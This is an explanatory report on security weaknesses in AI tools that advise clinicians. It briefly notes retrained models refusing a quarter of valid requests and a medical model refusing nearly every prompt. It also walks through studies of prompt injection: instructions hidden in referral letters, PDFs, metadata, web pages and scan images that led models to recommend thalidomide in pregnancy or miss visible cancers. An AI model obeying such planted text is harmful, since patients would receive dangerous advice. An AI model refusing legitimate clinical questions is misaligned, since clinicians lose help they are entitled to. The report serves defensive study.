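# Security vulnerabilities in AI systems that advise clinicians

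## What are clinical AI advisers, and what counts as a vulnerability in one?

A clinical AI adviser is software that uses a machine-learning model to help a doctor, nurse or pharmacist decide what to do for a patient. Some products answer typed questions. Others write up consultations, sort patients by urgency, renew prescriptions or read scans. Many newer products run on a large language model (LLM), which produces text by predicting what follows the text in its input. That input comes from many sources, and anyone who can add to it may be able to change the advice.

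In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 81% of US physicians said they used AI in their practice, up from 38% in 2023, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. Much of this use does not involve treatment decisions. Of the nearly 1,700 respondents, 39% use AI to summarise research and standards of care, 28% use it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% use it for help with diagnosis, according to O'Reilly (2026) in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*.

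### The kinds of tool

OpenEvidence, a chatbot that gives clinicians short answers with links to the supporting research, is the most widely used assistant of its kind in the United States. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports on a JAMA study of 271 million queries that 952,008 clinicians sent to it between January 2024 and June 2026, during which monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265. Three of the study's authors work for the company, which supplied the data. By September 2026 the chatbot was receiving more than 42 million questions a month, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026). A third of physicians' queries concerned treatment and management. About 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics, so doctors use the tool partly for subjects they know less well, where wrong answers are presumably harder to spot.

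Clinical decision support, in the strict sense, gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient's diagnosis or treatment, usually from inside the electronic health record. The distinction between this and a question-answering assistant is becoming less clear. The Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?* reports that Mount Sinai in New York announced in March 2026 that it would link to OpenEvidence from the patient's record, though the agreement gives the company no access to the hospital's patient data. PYMNTS's *OpenEvidence Brings Hands-Free Medical AI to 860,000 Clinicians* describes three health systems, including Cedars-Sinai, that built the product into their record workflow without a pilot stage. Whether the tool can read the chart matters for security, because text that someone has planted in a chart cannot reach a tool that never opens it.

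An AI scribe turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note. Over 40% of Australian general practitioners use one, according to an estimate by their college reported in Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. Scribes are also becoming advisers. Heidi, a Melbourne company whose software handles over two million consultations a week, now also sells a research tool for clinical questions. In Computer Weekly's *Aussie AI health-tech Heidi aims to cure clinical burnout*, Heidi's co-founder describes how a doctor could ask aloud for a dose check and a prescription, which the software would prepare for the doctor to confirm. That would make the software an agent, a model that can take actions through other software, such as reading a record or drafting an order.

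Triage tools sort patients by urgency, and *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists emergency departments among the places where LLMs do this. In prescription renewal, the clinician is less directly involved with the patient. In a Utah pilot run by the company Doctronic, an AI system deals with the patient directly and renews a drug that a licensed prescriber has already ordered. About 190 medicines were eligible in May 2026, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out controlled drugs, new prescriptions and changes of treatment, and requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the pilot's first phase.

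Image-reading software takes a scan, a skin photograph or a pathology slide and returns a label, a score or an outlined region. Older models accept only pixels, so an attacker has to alter the pixels. Newer models accept images and text together, and they also process any writing inside an image as text.

### How the model's input comes together

Suppose the tool is an LLM that can read the patient's chart. The doctor types one line, but the model receives several pages because ordinary software between them gathers material. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, call this software the orchestrator. In their model of a typical system, the orchestrator draws on the health-record platform and on outside resources, such as translation services and clinical databases, and writes the prompt that the LLM receives.

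That prompt usually has four parts. The system prompt, *s*, holds the developer's standing instructions: answer only clinical questions, cite sources, and so on. Next comes material from the patient's record, *r*. The orchestrator may also search a library of guidelines, or the web, and paste in the passages that match best, *d*; the name for this is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The clinician's question, *q*, often comes last. The software joins the pieces end to end,

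$$x = s \oplus r \oplus d \oplus q,$$

and cuts the result into tokens, which are words or bits of words. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far, $P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \ldots, t_n)$, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats until the answer is complete.

That expression doesn't record who wrote which token. Developers put markers around the parts and train models to give the system prompt more weight than the rest, but the markers are tokens too, and the training only shifts probabilities. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older problem in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers solved that problem at the root by fixing the command first, so that the database engine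 treats whatever arrives from the form as a value, even if it looks like a command. An LLM has no equivalent mechanism, and David C thinks it quite possible, though unproven, that it will never get a complete one. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) had earlier proposed a formal definition of the separation, along with a score for how much of it a given model has, which anyone can estimate from the model's outputs alone.

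### One patient, followed through the tool

Ruth Calder is an invented patient, aged 79, who takes the blood thinner apixaban for an irregular heartbeat. A clinic in another town has sent a referral letter as a PDF. Her chart holds a medication list. Her new doctor asks the tool whether the apixaban dose is still right, and the answer depends partly on her kidney function, which the letter reports. Other people's text can enter at each of these points:

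1. The letter. The clinic wrote it, but anyone with access to the clinic's system or email could have altered it, and Mrs Calder may have uploaded it herself. The tool extracts all the text in the file, including any that a person looking at the page would miss.
2. The medication list. Some entries come from a pharmacy feed and some from a form she filled in, and there is a free-text comment field.
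3. Older notes. If a scribe wrote up her last visit, things that she or a relative said in the room are now text in the chart.
4. Retrieved passages. The orchestrator looks up dosing guidance. Whoever can edit the hospital's library, or publish a web page that the search finds, can put words into the prompt.
5. Software in between. A letter in Spanish would pass through an outside translation service, and plug-ins may handle the text as well. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* warns that compromised components of this kind can inject text without the user's knowledge.
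6. The question. The doctor types it, so it ought to be the safest part, unless she pastes in an email from the patient's son.

Outsiders normally cannot write to the system prompt, though a supplier can.

Suppose someone has tampered with the letter. They might change the kidney result, an old kind of forgery that would mislead a human reader too. They might instead add a sentence telling the software to recommend a higher dose. A doctor who noticed such a sentence would call the clinic, but the model may follow the instruction. Or they might add something that gives no order but could sway the reader, such as a made-up note that experts now agree on the higher dose.

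Products differ in how many of these entry points they have. With a plain link like Mount Sinai's, information from the chart gets in only if the doctor copies it across. With a renewal system, the patient talks to the AI directly.

### What the attacks are called

Prompt injection means putting text into a model's input so that the model follows an attacker's instruction. It is direct if the text comes through the conversation and indirect if the text is in material the model reads, such as Mrs Calder's letter. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark for medical prompt injection, includes both kinds, with hostile text placed either in the clinician's query or in a retrieved document, such as a doctored guideline update.

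Usage varies in borderline cases. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) counts text that persuades the system as well as text that instructs it, so the made-up expert consensus would qualify. This wider definition matters in practice because even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would stop only the sentence addressed to the software, not the false consensus, which the model is supposed to read as data and take into account.

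In a jailbreak, the user manipulates a model into producing output that its developer has forbidden, for example by presenting a request as fiction or teaching material, as Goh and colleagues describe. Data poisoning means planting false or malicious material in the data that a model trains on or retrieves from. It overlaps with indirect injection. A falsified guideline in the hospital's library is poisoned data, and it is also an injection if it contains an instruction to the model. An adversarial example is an input, often an image, with changes that are too slight for a person to notice but cause the model to misread it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), catalogues such terms more fully.

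### Error or vulnerability?

All of these tools also make mistakes that nobody provoked. Information Age reports that one evaluation of 7,545 AI-written clinic notes found that omissions, invented content and accidental inclusions were common. A scribe that drops the line about Mrs Calder's kidney tests once in a few hundred visits, with no pattern, is making an ordinary error. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can trigger on purpose, or that a foreseeable input triggers reliably.

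A weakness can be a vulnerability even if nobody means to exploit it. One definition of vulnerability that NIST collects is a weakness that "could be accidentally triggered or intentionally exploited", and NIST's entry for *threat source* also includes accidents. For example, if a clinic's letters always print the old dose in the first column, and the tool always treats it as the current dose, the tool has a vulnerability even though the clinic meant no harm.

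The distinction affects how to read an accuracy figure. An error rate is an average over the cases that happen to turn up, but an attacker looks for a case that fails. A tool could answer 99 dosing questions in 100 correctly and still be wrong every time a certain sentence appears in the letter.

Some cases are hard to classify as either vulnerabilities or ordinary errors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that a dispensing record shows what pharmacies have handed out but does not reliably include laboratory results. A renewal system that works from dispensing records alone could miss a decline in Mrs Calder's kidney function every time, unless she happened to mention it. There is no attacker, but the situation is foreseeable and the failure repeats, so "vulnerability" fits better than "ordinary error". The office defends the pilot on the grounds that many conventional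 renewals rely on no better information. It nonetheless proposed extra conditions for apixaban: screening questions about bleeding before each refill, a physician visit at around day 90, and current laboratory values on file.

### Who might attack, and with what access

A threat model lists what needs protecting, who might attack it, what access they have and what they stand to gain. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, wrote one for an application that writes medical reports. What needs protecting there is the patient records, hidden material such as the system prompt, a library of reference X-rays, and the integrity of the report itself. Kearns considers the report's integrity the most specific to clinical use, because an altered report looks normal and the error may go unnoticed until it has influenced care. Nagaraja and Bahsi sort attackers' goals into leaking records, disrupting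 access to the service and interfering with medical procedures, and harmful advice belongs in the last group.

| Who | Access | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or relative | Portal messages, forms, uploaded letters, speech that a scribe records; with a renewal system, the conversation itself | A drug or dose that a prescriber would refuse; a more favourable record |
| Insider | A staff account that can write in the chart or edit the guideline library | Money, revenge, hiding a mistake |
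| Supplier | The model, the system prompt, plug-ins, retrieved content | Sales of a favoured product |
| Outside criminal | A stolen staff account, a compromised supplier, a web page that the tool retrieves | Records to sell, extortion, disruption |
| Clinician bypassing limits | The conversation | Speed, or an answer that the developer has blocked |

The clinician is the odd one out, since she probably means well and it is the patient who bears the risk.

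Published tests usually assume a weaker attacker than this. In *The Model Knows Better*, the attacker can add text to the record but cannot change the question. In *MPIB*, the attacker controls the query or the retrieved documents but never the system prompt. Kearns tested attacks by people who can write in the chart's free-text fields or in the reference library, and by a logged-in user who alters a request on its way to the server, but not by the operator of a malicious outside tool. None of these attackers can access the model's internals, and most need only a place to add text. Ordinary access controls help less than one might expect because, as Kearns notes, designers built them for human users, and an agent that assembles prompts from several sources opens paths around them.

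Estimates of how likely these attacks are still depend on judgement. Nagaraja and Bahsi score likelihood from 1 to 5, based on how much an attacker must know about clinical workflow and how technically difficult the attack is, then multiply that by a score for harm. Their lowest likelihood rating, "rare", goes to attacks that need insider access or unusual conditions. That seems too low for attacks that need insider access in a hospital, where many people can type into the same chart.

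## How can the words in a prompt produce harmful advice?

Someone who tampers with Mrs Calder's referral letter can insert an instruction to the model or a false statement about the patient. The false statement might cite a nonexistent blood test whose result seems to call for more apixaban. The model may accept this as fact and reason from it, as it does with the true lines around it. Researchers have mostly tested the two methods separately, though an attacker can combine them.

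### Instructions that the model obeys

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, December 2025), Ro Woon Lee and colleagues tested whether instructions added to a patient's message could make a model recommend unsafe treatment. They wrote 12 scenarios, each a six-turn conversation in which a patient describes a complaint, asks for treatment, gets a recommendation, asks whether it is safe and receives follow-up advice. Their software added the attacker's text to the patient's message at turn 3, when the model already had the clinical background. The attack counted as a success if the model recommended the unsafe treatment at turn 4. They ran each scenario on each of three small commercial models, three times with the added text and three times without it as a control, for a total of 216 dialogues.

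Five of the authors, all board-certified clinicians, sorted the scenarios into three harm levels. The moderate level covers red ginseng for diabetes, high blood pressure or an infection in pregnancy, where the main worry is a delay in proper treatment. The high level covers ginseng for a patient with cancer or rectal bleeding, and the opioid oxycodone for a severe cough. The extremely high level covers oxycodone for a tension headache or toothache, the painkiller meperidine for someone on an antidepressant that interacts dangerously with it, and thalidomide and methotrexate, which damage a fetus, for pregnant women.

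The attack text came in two forms. The "context-aware" form used details about the patient to steer the model towards a chosen product in terms that fit ordinary medical reasoning. The "evidence-fabrication" form supplied a fake meta-analysis or guideline excerpt attributed to a reputable source. Lee and colleagues used fabricated evidence for all the extremely high-harm scenarios and the context-aware form for all the others, so their results can't show which form works better. Fabricated evidence also mixes the two mechanisms, since the model gets an order together with a false reason for following it.

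The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 dialogues, or 94.4%. In the controls, the models gave the unsafe recommendation in 4 of 108.

| Model | Scenarios | Unsafe advice at the main recommendation | Still unsafe at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All 12 | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | All 12 | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | All 12 | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | Thalidomide only | 5 of 5 | Dialogue ended at turn 4 |
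| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thalidomide only | 5 of 5 | Dialogue ended at turn 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Thalidomide only | 4 of 5 | Dialogue ended at turn 4 |

The published figures for high and extremely high harm appear to be swapped. The paper reports 27 of 27 for moderate harm, 42 of 45 for high and 33 of 36 for extremely high. But there were four high-harm scenarios and five extremely high ones, each with nine attacked dialogues, so the totals should be 36 and 45. The failures also fit a swap, since all six came from Claude 3 Haiku, three on thalidomide (extremely high harm) and three on oxycodone for coughs (high harm). The correct rates are therefore almost certainly 91.7% for high harm and 93.3% for extremely high harm. The difference is small, but the paper's abstract gives 91.7% for the worst category, and other writers are likely to repeat it.

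Either way, attacks obtained dangerous advice about as easily as mild advice. The most dangerous scenarios also had more elaborate attack text, so this result doesn't show that the models responded to dangerous and mild requests in the same way.

By turn 6 the patient had asked about safety, which gave the model a chance to correct itself, but the unsafe advice persisted in 75 of 108 dialogues (69.4%). It persisted most often for ginseng (41 of 45) and less often for the pregnancy drugs (11 of 18), meperidine (5 of 9) and oxycodone (18 of 36). The oxycodone figure overstates the attack's effect, because 10 of the 36 oxycodone controls also contained mildly inappropriate advice at that point. Some persistence is to be expected, because a chat model's input includes the earlier turns, so the model continues from text that contains its own bad recommendation.

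### What fifteen runs on the larger models can show

In October 2025 Lee and colleagues tried a refined attack on three flagship models, using only the thalidomide scenario. They ran it five times per model, with the hidden text in the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so four times. In Claude's fifth run, the injected content appeared and the model then corrected itself. Without the attack, none of the three recommended the drug in five runs each.

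Five runs per model are too few to estimate an attack's success rate precisely. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of five successes in five tries is $p^5$, or about 3% for an attack that works half the time. The usual 95% confidence interval is roughly 48% to 100% for five out of five, and about 28% to over 99% for four out of five, so the test gives no reason to think Claude Sonnet 4.5 is safer than the other two. All fifteen runs used one scenario and one kind of attack, so they measure only how repeatable that attack was, not how the models respond to other drugs or other wording.

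Claude 3 Haiku had refused to recommend thalidomide in all three of its runs, but the newer models were tested with a different attack, so the comparison does not show that newer models are easier to fool.

The small test shows that, in October 2025, an attack existed that could get a leading model from each of three companies to recommend thalidomide to a pregnant woman. This matters for security because an attacker needs only one attack that works. However, the test is nearly useless for estimating how often such attacks would succeed across medicine.

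### How realistic is the access?

In their main test, Lee and colleagues assumed that malicious code in the user's browser could change a message before it was sent to the model. They suggest that this code could come from a compromised browser extension or third-party plug-in. This is possible, but it requires the attacker to already have a lot of control. Code that can rewrite the question could probably also rewrite the answer on the screen, without manipulating the model at all. The advantage of manipulating the model is that it will also generate arguments for the bad advice when the user asks a follow-up question.

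For a tool like the one Mrs Calder's doctor uses, hostile text is more likely to arrive in a letter, a chart entry or a retrieved page, sometimes where no human reader would see it. The model receives such text as background material, whereas Lee and colleagues put theirs in the user's own message, which models normally treat as something to act on. Their 94.4% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for a tampered letter, and could be too high. It is also weak evidence about a finished product with its own filters, because they tested general-purpose models directly.

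The dialogues were also between a chatbot and a patient, with no clinician involved. Few doctors would prescribe thalidomide for morning sickness because a chatbot suggested it, but oxycodone for a bad cough is a less obvious error, and a wrong apixaban dose is less obvious still.

A supplier has better access than any of these attackers because it writes the system prompt. *Assessing the system instruction vulnerabilities* found that malicious instructions in the system prompt could covertly turn commercial models into health disinformation chatbots, which made claims such as that garlic can replace antibiotics. The same was possible in OpenAI's GPT Store, where people share customised versions of ChatGPT. A clinician using such a chatbot would see the conversation but not the malicious instructions.

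Instructions that are stated openly and don't come from an attacker can also produce harmful advice. A Mount Sinai team tested open but unsafe instructions in a study published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* describes prompts that asked 20 models to skip recommended blood tests to save work, sometimes as an urgent request or a supervisor's order. The models had to pick one of four actions. They picked a harmful one 16.6% of the time, or 10.1% with a short safety reminder in the prompt, according to Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*.

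Pressure from the user seems to explain a good part of this. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites what appears to be the same work as showing that harmful decisions rose from 9.6% to 16% when the prompt applied social pressure. Even 16% is far below the rate in Lee and colleagues' attacks. Part of the gap may come from the format, since these models chose from a list that included the safe actions.

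### False statements that the model builds on

An attacker can mislead a model with a false statement, without needing it to obey an instruction. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. Physicians checked the cases. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples of the inventions, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The team gave the cases to six LLMs and counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail as if it were real.

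The models failed in 50% to 82% of cases. The abstract gives this as the range across all prompting methods, but it also reports a lower figure for GPT-4o with a warning, so the range presumably excludes runs with a warning. Short vignettes produced slightly more failures than long ones with the same medical content.

Omar and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was a line in the prompt reminding the model that the information it had received might be inaccurate, as Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* explains. This lowered the average rate at which the models elaborated on false details from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Eyal Klang, one of the senior authors, said the warning cut errors nearly in half. That is fair for GPT-4o, but the average reduction across the six models was a third.

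The second remedy was to set the temperature to zero, and it made no significant difference. Temperature controls how much chance there is in the choice of the next token. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. As $T$ approaches zero, the top-scoring token gets nearly all the probability and the model always picks it. That removes unlucky draws. It cannot help when the top-scoring continuation is already an explanation of what serum neurostatin measures. The null result therefore suggests that the models' preferred answer was the wrong one, and that bad luck in sampling played little part.

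A model can fail this test without causing harm, since it may write a confident paragraph about a nonexistent blood test and still recommend the right treatment. But these failures can happen without an attacker. Mahmud Omar, the first author, says the models were misled "whether those errors are intentional or accidental", and a scribe that mishears the name of a test could trigger the same response.

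A model may accept an invented test because it lacks the knowledge to reject it, since the test resembles a real but rare one and no model can have memorised every test in medicine. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) ruled out this explanation by using pairs of names for the same drug, such as acetaminophen and Tylenol, which earlier work had shown the models could match almost perfectly. The prompts asked for text that made sense only if the two were different drugs, such as an explanation of why one is safer than the other.

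GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 of these requests, and the smaller Llama 3 model complied with 47. The larger Llama 3 model did best of the five but refused fewer than half. The models had the knowledge to recognize that the requests were absurd but did not use it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards helpfulness, which teaches models to carry out requests more than to question them.

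Their remedies support that explanation. When the prompt told the models that they were allowed to refuse and reminded them to recall the relevant facts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the correct reason in 47 of 50 cases. With both hints, the small Llama model refused 33 of 50 requests but did not give the correct reason.

Further training on 300 examples of illogical requests worked better still. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate for illogical requests about cancer drugs absent from those examples rose from 12% to 100%, and it gave the correct reason in 79 of 100 cases. However, the retrained GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 sensible requests, and the retrained small Llama with only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a reasonable balance because the models explained their refusals. A doctor might disagree if her tool refused a quarter of her valid questions, although 20 requests are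 too few to estimate the rate precisely.

### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of either Lee and colleagues' test or the invented-detail test on models released in 2026. The closest experiment is *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used another model to write false sentences for 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions, with each sentence supporting one of the wrong options. In one example, a made-up official threshold led a model to switch from the correct management of a melanoma to the wrong one.

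Each model answered the plain question first and then the same question with one false sentence added. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. On average, 51.5% of originally correct answers became wrong, which is how Zhou and colleagues define attack success. Most of these answers changed to the option that the false sentence supported (45.4% of originally correct answers), so the sentence usually led the model to a particular wrong answer rather than just causing random errors.

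Newer and more knowledgeable models were not reliably harder to mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, scored highest on the plain questions, at 83.5%, but abandoned 65.0% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4, at its medium reasoning setting, scored 81.3% and abandoned 36.1%.

Attacks succeeded far less often when the prompt also contained a true sentence supporting the correct option, alongside false sentences supporting all the others. The success rate dropped to 18.7%, and to under 10% for the stronger commercial models. So a model can often choose correctly between conflicting claims, but it does worst when the prompt contains only the false one. A tampered letter could easily create that situation, because the letter may be the only source of Mrs Calder's kidney result.

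Two features of the test probably push the rates up. A model taking an exam may treat an added sentence as part of the hypothetical case, as a student would. Also, a panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample of the questions and judged the original answer still correct in 84.3% of their reviews, so changing the answer may not have been a mistake in the rest. The panel found serious potential harm in 38.2% of the misled responses it reviewed, so many of the successful attacks would have mattered less to a patient.

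*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower estimate. They asked five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 500 questions from US National Institutes of Health websites, and had the user assert something false. Over 1.2 million trials, the models endorsed the falsehood 2.5% of the time when it came with the question. When the user waited for a correct answer and then challenged it, the models accepted the falsehood 7.0% of the time. That second rate varied by model, from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS-120B also graded all the answers, including its own, though its grades agreed closely with those of two human raters.

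The tests that found 7% and 51.5% used different models, but they also differed in nearly every other way. Ping and colleagues asked questions whose answers are on public health websites and probably appeared many times in the models' training data, and the models replied in their own words. Zhou and colleagues included very hard exam questions that offered a plausible wrong option. The choice of question also mattered a great deal within Ping and colleagues' data. When the false claim came with the question, the odds of a false answer were about 67 times as high for a question that tended to draw false answers as for an average question, but only about 3 times as high for a model that tended to give them as for an average model. A single percentage for how often LLMs accept false medical statements would mostly reflect which statements the testers chose.

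### Why clinical wording raises acceptance

In *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar and a partly different group of colleagues compared false claims from different kinds of text. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* lists three sources: real hospital discharge summaries with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 cases written by physicians. One altered summary told patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as normal advice. Mount Sinai mentions nine models and over a million prompts, but HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* gives 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts.

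The models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that they accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit. Klang's explanation, in a statement quoted by Reuters, is that the wording of a claim affects these models more than its accuracy does.

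That comparison alone doesn't prove his point, because the claims differed as well as the style. A model's training data probably includes the many online rebuttals of popular health myths, but nobody has published a rebuttal of an invented line in a discharge note.

Better evidence comes from keeping a claim the same and changing the text around it. The same study presented each claim neutrally and then with ten kinds of bad argument. Most of these made the models less likely to accept the claim. Dennstädt reports that acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points when the prompt said that many people supported the claim. Acceptance rose when the prompt cited an endorsement by an experienced senior clinician or warned that ignoring the claim could have serious consequences.

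Two of the other experiments had similar results. Zhou and colleagues' false sentences succeeded 69.5% of the time when presented as guidelines, discharge notes or standard procedures, against an average of 51.5%. In Ping and colleagues' challenges, users who called themselves physicians persuaded the model in 9.0% of trials, compared with 8.2% for medical students, 5.8% for nurses and 5.1% for laypeople. Medical students succeeded more often than nurses, so the success rate did not simply rise with claimed clinical experience.

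Why would a model behave this way? Part of the answer is probably that official wording is, most of the time, good evidence. A reader who weighs a surprising claim should combine how likely it is on medical grounds with how often such text turns out to be right:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{false})}.$$

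Suppose, using invented numbers, that the medical odds are 20 to 1 against a claim, but a discharge note is 40 times as likely to contain it if it is true as if it is false. The combined odds are then 2 to 1 in favour. An LLM doesn't work through this calculation, but its training also pushes it towards accepting the claim, because assuming that the earlier lines of a discharge note are true usually helps it predict the rest.

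Doctors reason in much the same way, and they are right to trust a hospital letter more than a forum post. But a doctor can check where the letter came from or call the clinic. The model in these tests had only the wording, which anyone can imitate. Ping and colleagues believe that later training teaches models to defer to users who claim expertise, which may add to the problem. None of these experiments looked inside the models to separate the two causes.

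Size and specialist training have only partly protected models against false claims. Larger models in the Lancet study tended to accept fewer of them, with exceptions, according to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*. Some models with extra medical training did worse than general ones. One medically trained model, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer nearly every prompt.

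GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, the best result among the usable models, but it had elaborated on 53% of the invented details in the 2025 vignettes. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap. At least some of the Lancet prompts contained a direct question about whether a recommendation was medically correct, which encourages the model to check. Mrs Calder's doctor asks about a dose, and nothing in her question prompts the model to check whether the letter is correct.

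Invented citations help an attacker less reliably than a confident tone does. Ping and colleagues found that fake guidelines from a fictitious organisation raised acceptance of a false claim from 2.0% to 3.1% when the claim came with the opening question. The same kind of support lowered acceptance from 8.7% to 5.7% when the user was challenging an answer the model had already given. This may be because the models spent more of their written reasoning examining the evidence when it contradicted something they had just said. With no sources to examine, they more often reconsidered their own answer and abandoned it.

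## How do instructions hidden in records, images and web pages reach the model?

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in something the tool may later read, such as Mrs Calder's referral letter. The attacker never has to log in to the tool or see the doctor's conversation with it. The letter goes into her chart, and the instruction has no effect until someone asks a question that makes the tool open the letter. That could happen the same afternoon, or two years later with a tool that did not exist when the attacker wrote the text. The same text can work many times, because every tool that opens the letter reads it, and text on a web page can reach tools in many hospitals.

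Planted text is indirect injection if it contains an instruction to the model. If it only states something false, such as a wrong kidney result, it is a form of data poisoning. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, calls the use of false or misleading statements an "attack by content". Instructions should be easier to detect than false statements, because there is no legitimate reason for a referral letter to address software.

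### Where the text can sit

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists emails, tool responses and stored memories as places where an attacker can put instructions. These are in addition to the letters, notes and retrieved passages in Mrs Calder's case.

A typed letter saved as a PDF can contain text that the model receives but the clinician cannot see. The PDF stores each character with its size, colour and position, which a viewer uses to draw the page. Software that prepares the file for an LLM often keeps only the characters. White text on a white background is therefore invisible on the page but indistinguishable from the other text in the prompt.

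A scanned letter is a picture, so software has to recognise the writing before an LLM can use it. Many scanned PDFs also contain an invisible, searchable text layer, which does not have to match the picture. Medical images often have writing on them too, such as the patient's name, a left or right marker, or measurements. A model may read words there that are too faint or small for a busy radiologist to notice.

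DICOM, the standard format for medical scans, stores metadata (information about the file) alongside the picture. This metadata includes free-text fields for descriptions and comments, and a viewer may display only some of them. Instructions hidden in those fields reach the model only if the software sends the fields along with the picture, which some software may do.

Web pages often contain text that the browser doesn't display. Some of it has a legitimate purpose, such as descriptions for screen readers used by blind people. A tool that fetches the page's code may pass this hidden text to the model along with the visible article.

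Instructions in a patient portal message need no disguise. If a tool drafts the reply, the model processes the message first, and a hurried clinician may pay more attention to the draft than to the later paragraphs of the message. The same applies to any long record a clinician asks a tool to summarise, because the clinician wants to avoid reading the original.

Kearns points out that database tampering, an older kind of intrusion, also becomes a way to inject prompts when software builds prompts from the database. BJGP Life's *Prompt injection attacks* describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which instructions embedded in an email could make the model expose private data. Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected.

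Researchers have tested hidden instructions in images and web pages more than in other carriers. It is clear how instructions in referral letters, portal messages and file metadata could reach the model, but measured success rates seem to be lacking.

### Cancer images with instructions written on them

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2025) tested whether an instruction could make a model overlook a visible cancer. The researchers used one image from each of 18 patients with confirmed cancer, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides of tissue. They asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template.

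The attack was a short instruction to name the organ and say it looked healthy. The researchers either typed it into the prompt beside the question, wrote it into the scan, or wrote it into a separate image that the model received just before the scan. They varied the size and contrast of the text in the images, which made some of it hard for a person to notice. The typed version is not in itself indirect injection, but malicious software between the clinician and the model could add the same words.

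Clusmann and colleagues tested Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. They also wanted to include Gemini 1.5, but its safeguards stopped it from processing radiology images.

| Model | Lesions missed without the instruction | Lesions missed with it | Share of otherwise detected lesions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
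| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

The last column does not come from the paper, which defines attack success as the simple difference between the two miss rates. That measure makes GPT-4o (67 points) look easier to attack than Reka Core (51 points). But Reka Core missed 41% of lesions anyway, so there were fewer left for the attack to hide. If $m_0$ is the miss rate without the instruction and $m_1$ the rate with it, then

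$$\frac{m_1 - m_0}{1 - m_0}$$

is roughly the share of lesions that the model would have found but for the attack. By that measure the two models did equally badly.

The rates combine all the ways of delivering the instruction. Typing it and writing it into the scan both did a lot of harm, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less affected than the other models. Putting it in the preceding image worked less well. All types of image were vulnerable, and the average difference in miss rates ranged from 32 percentage points for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61 for tissue slides.

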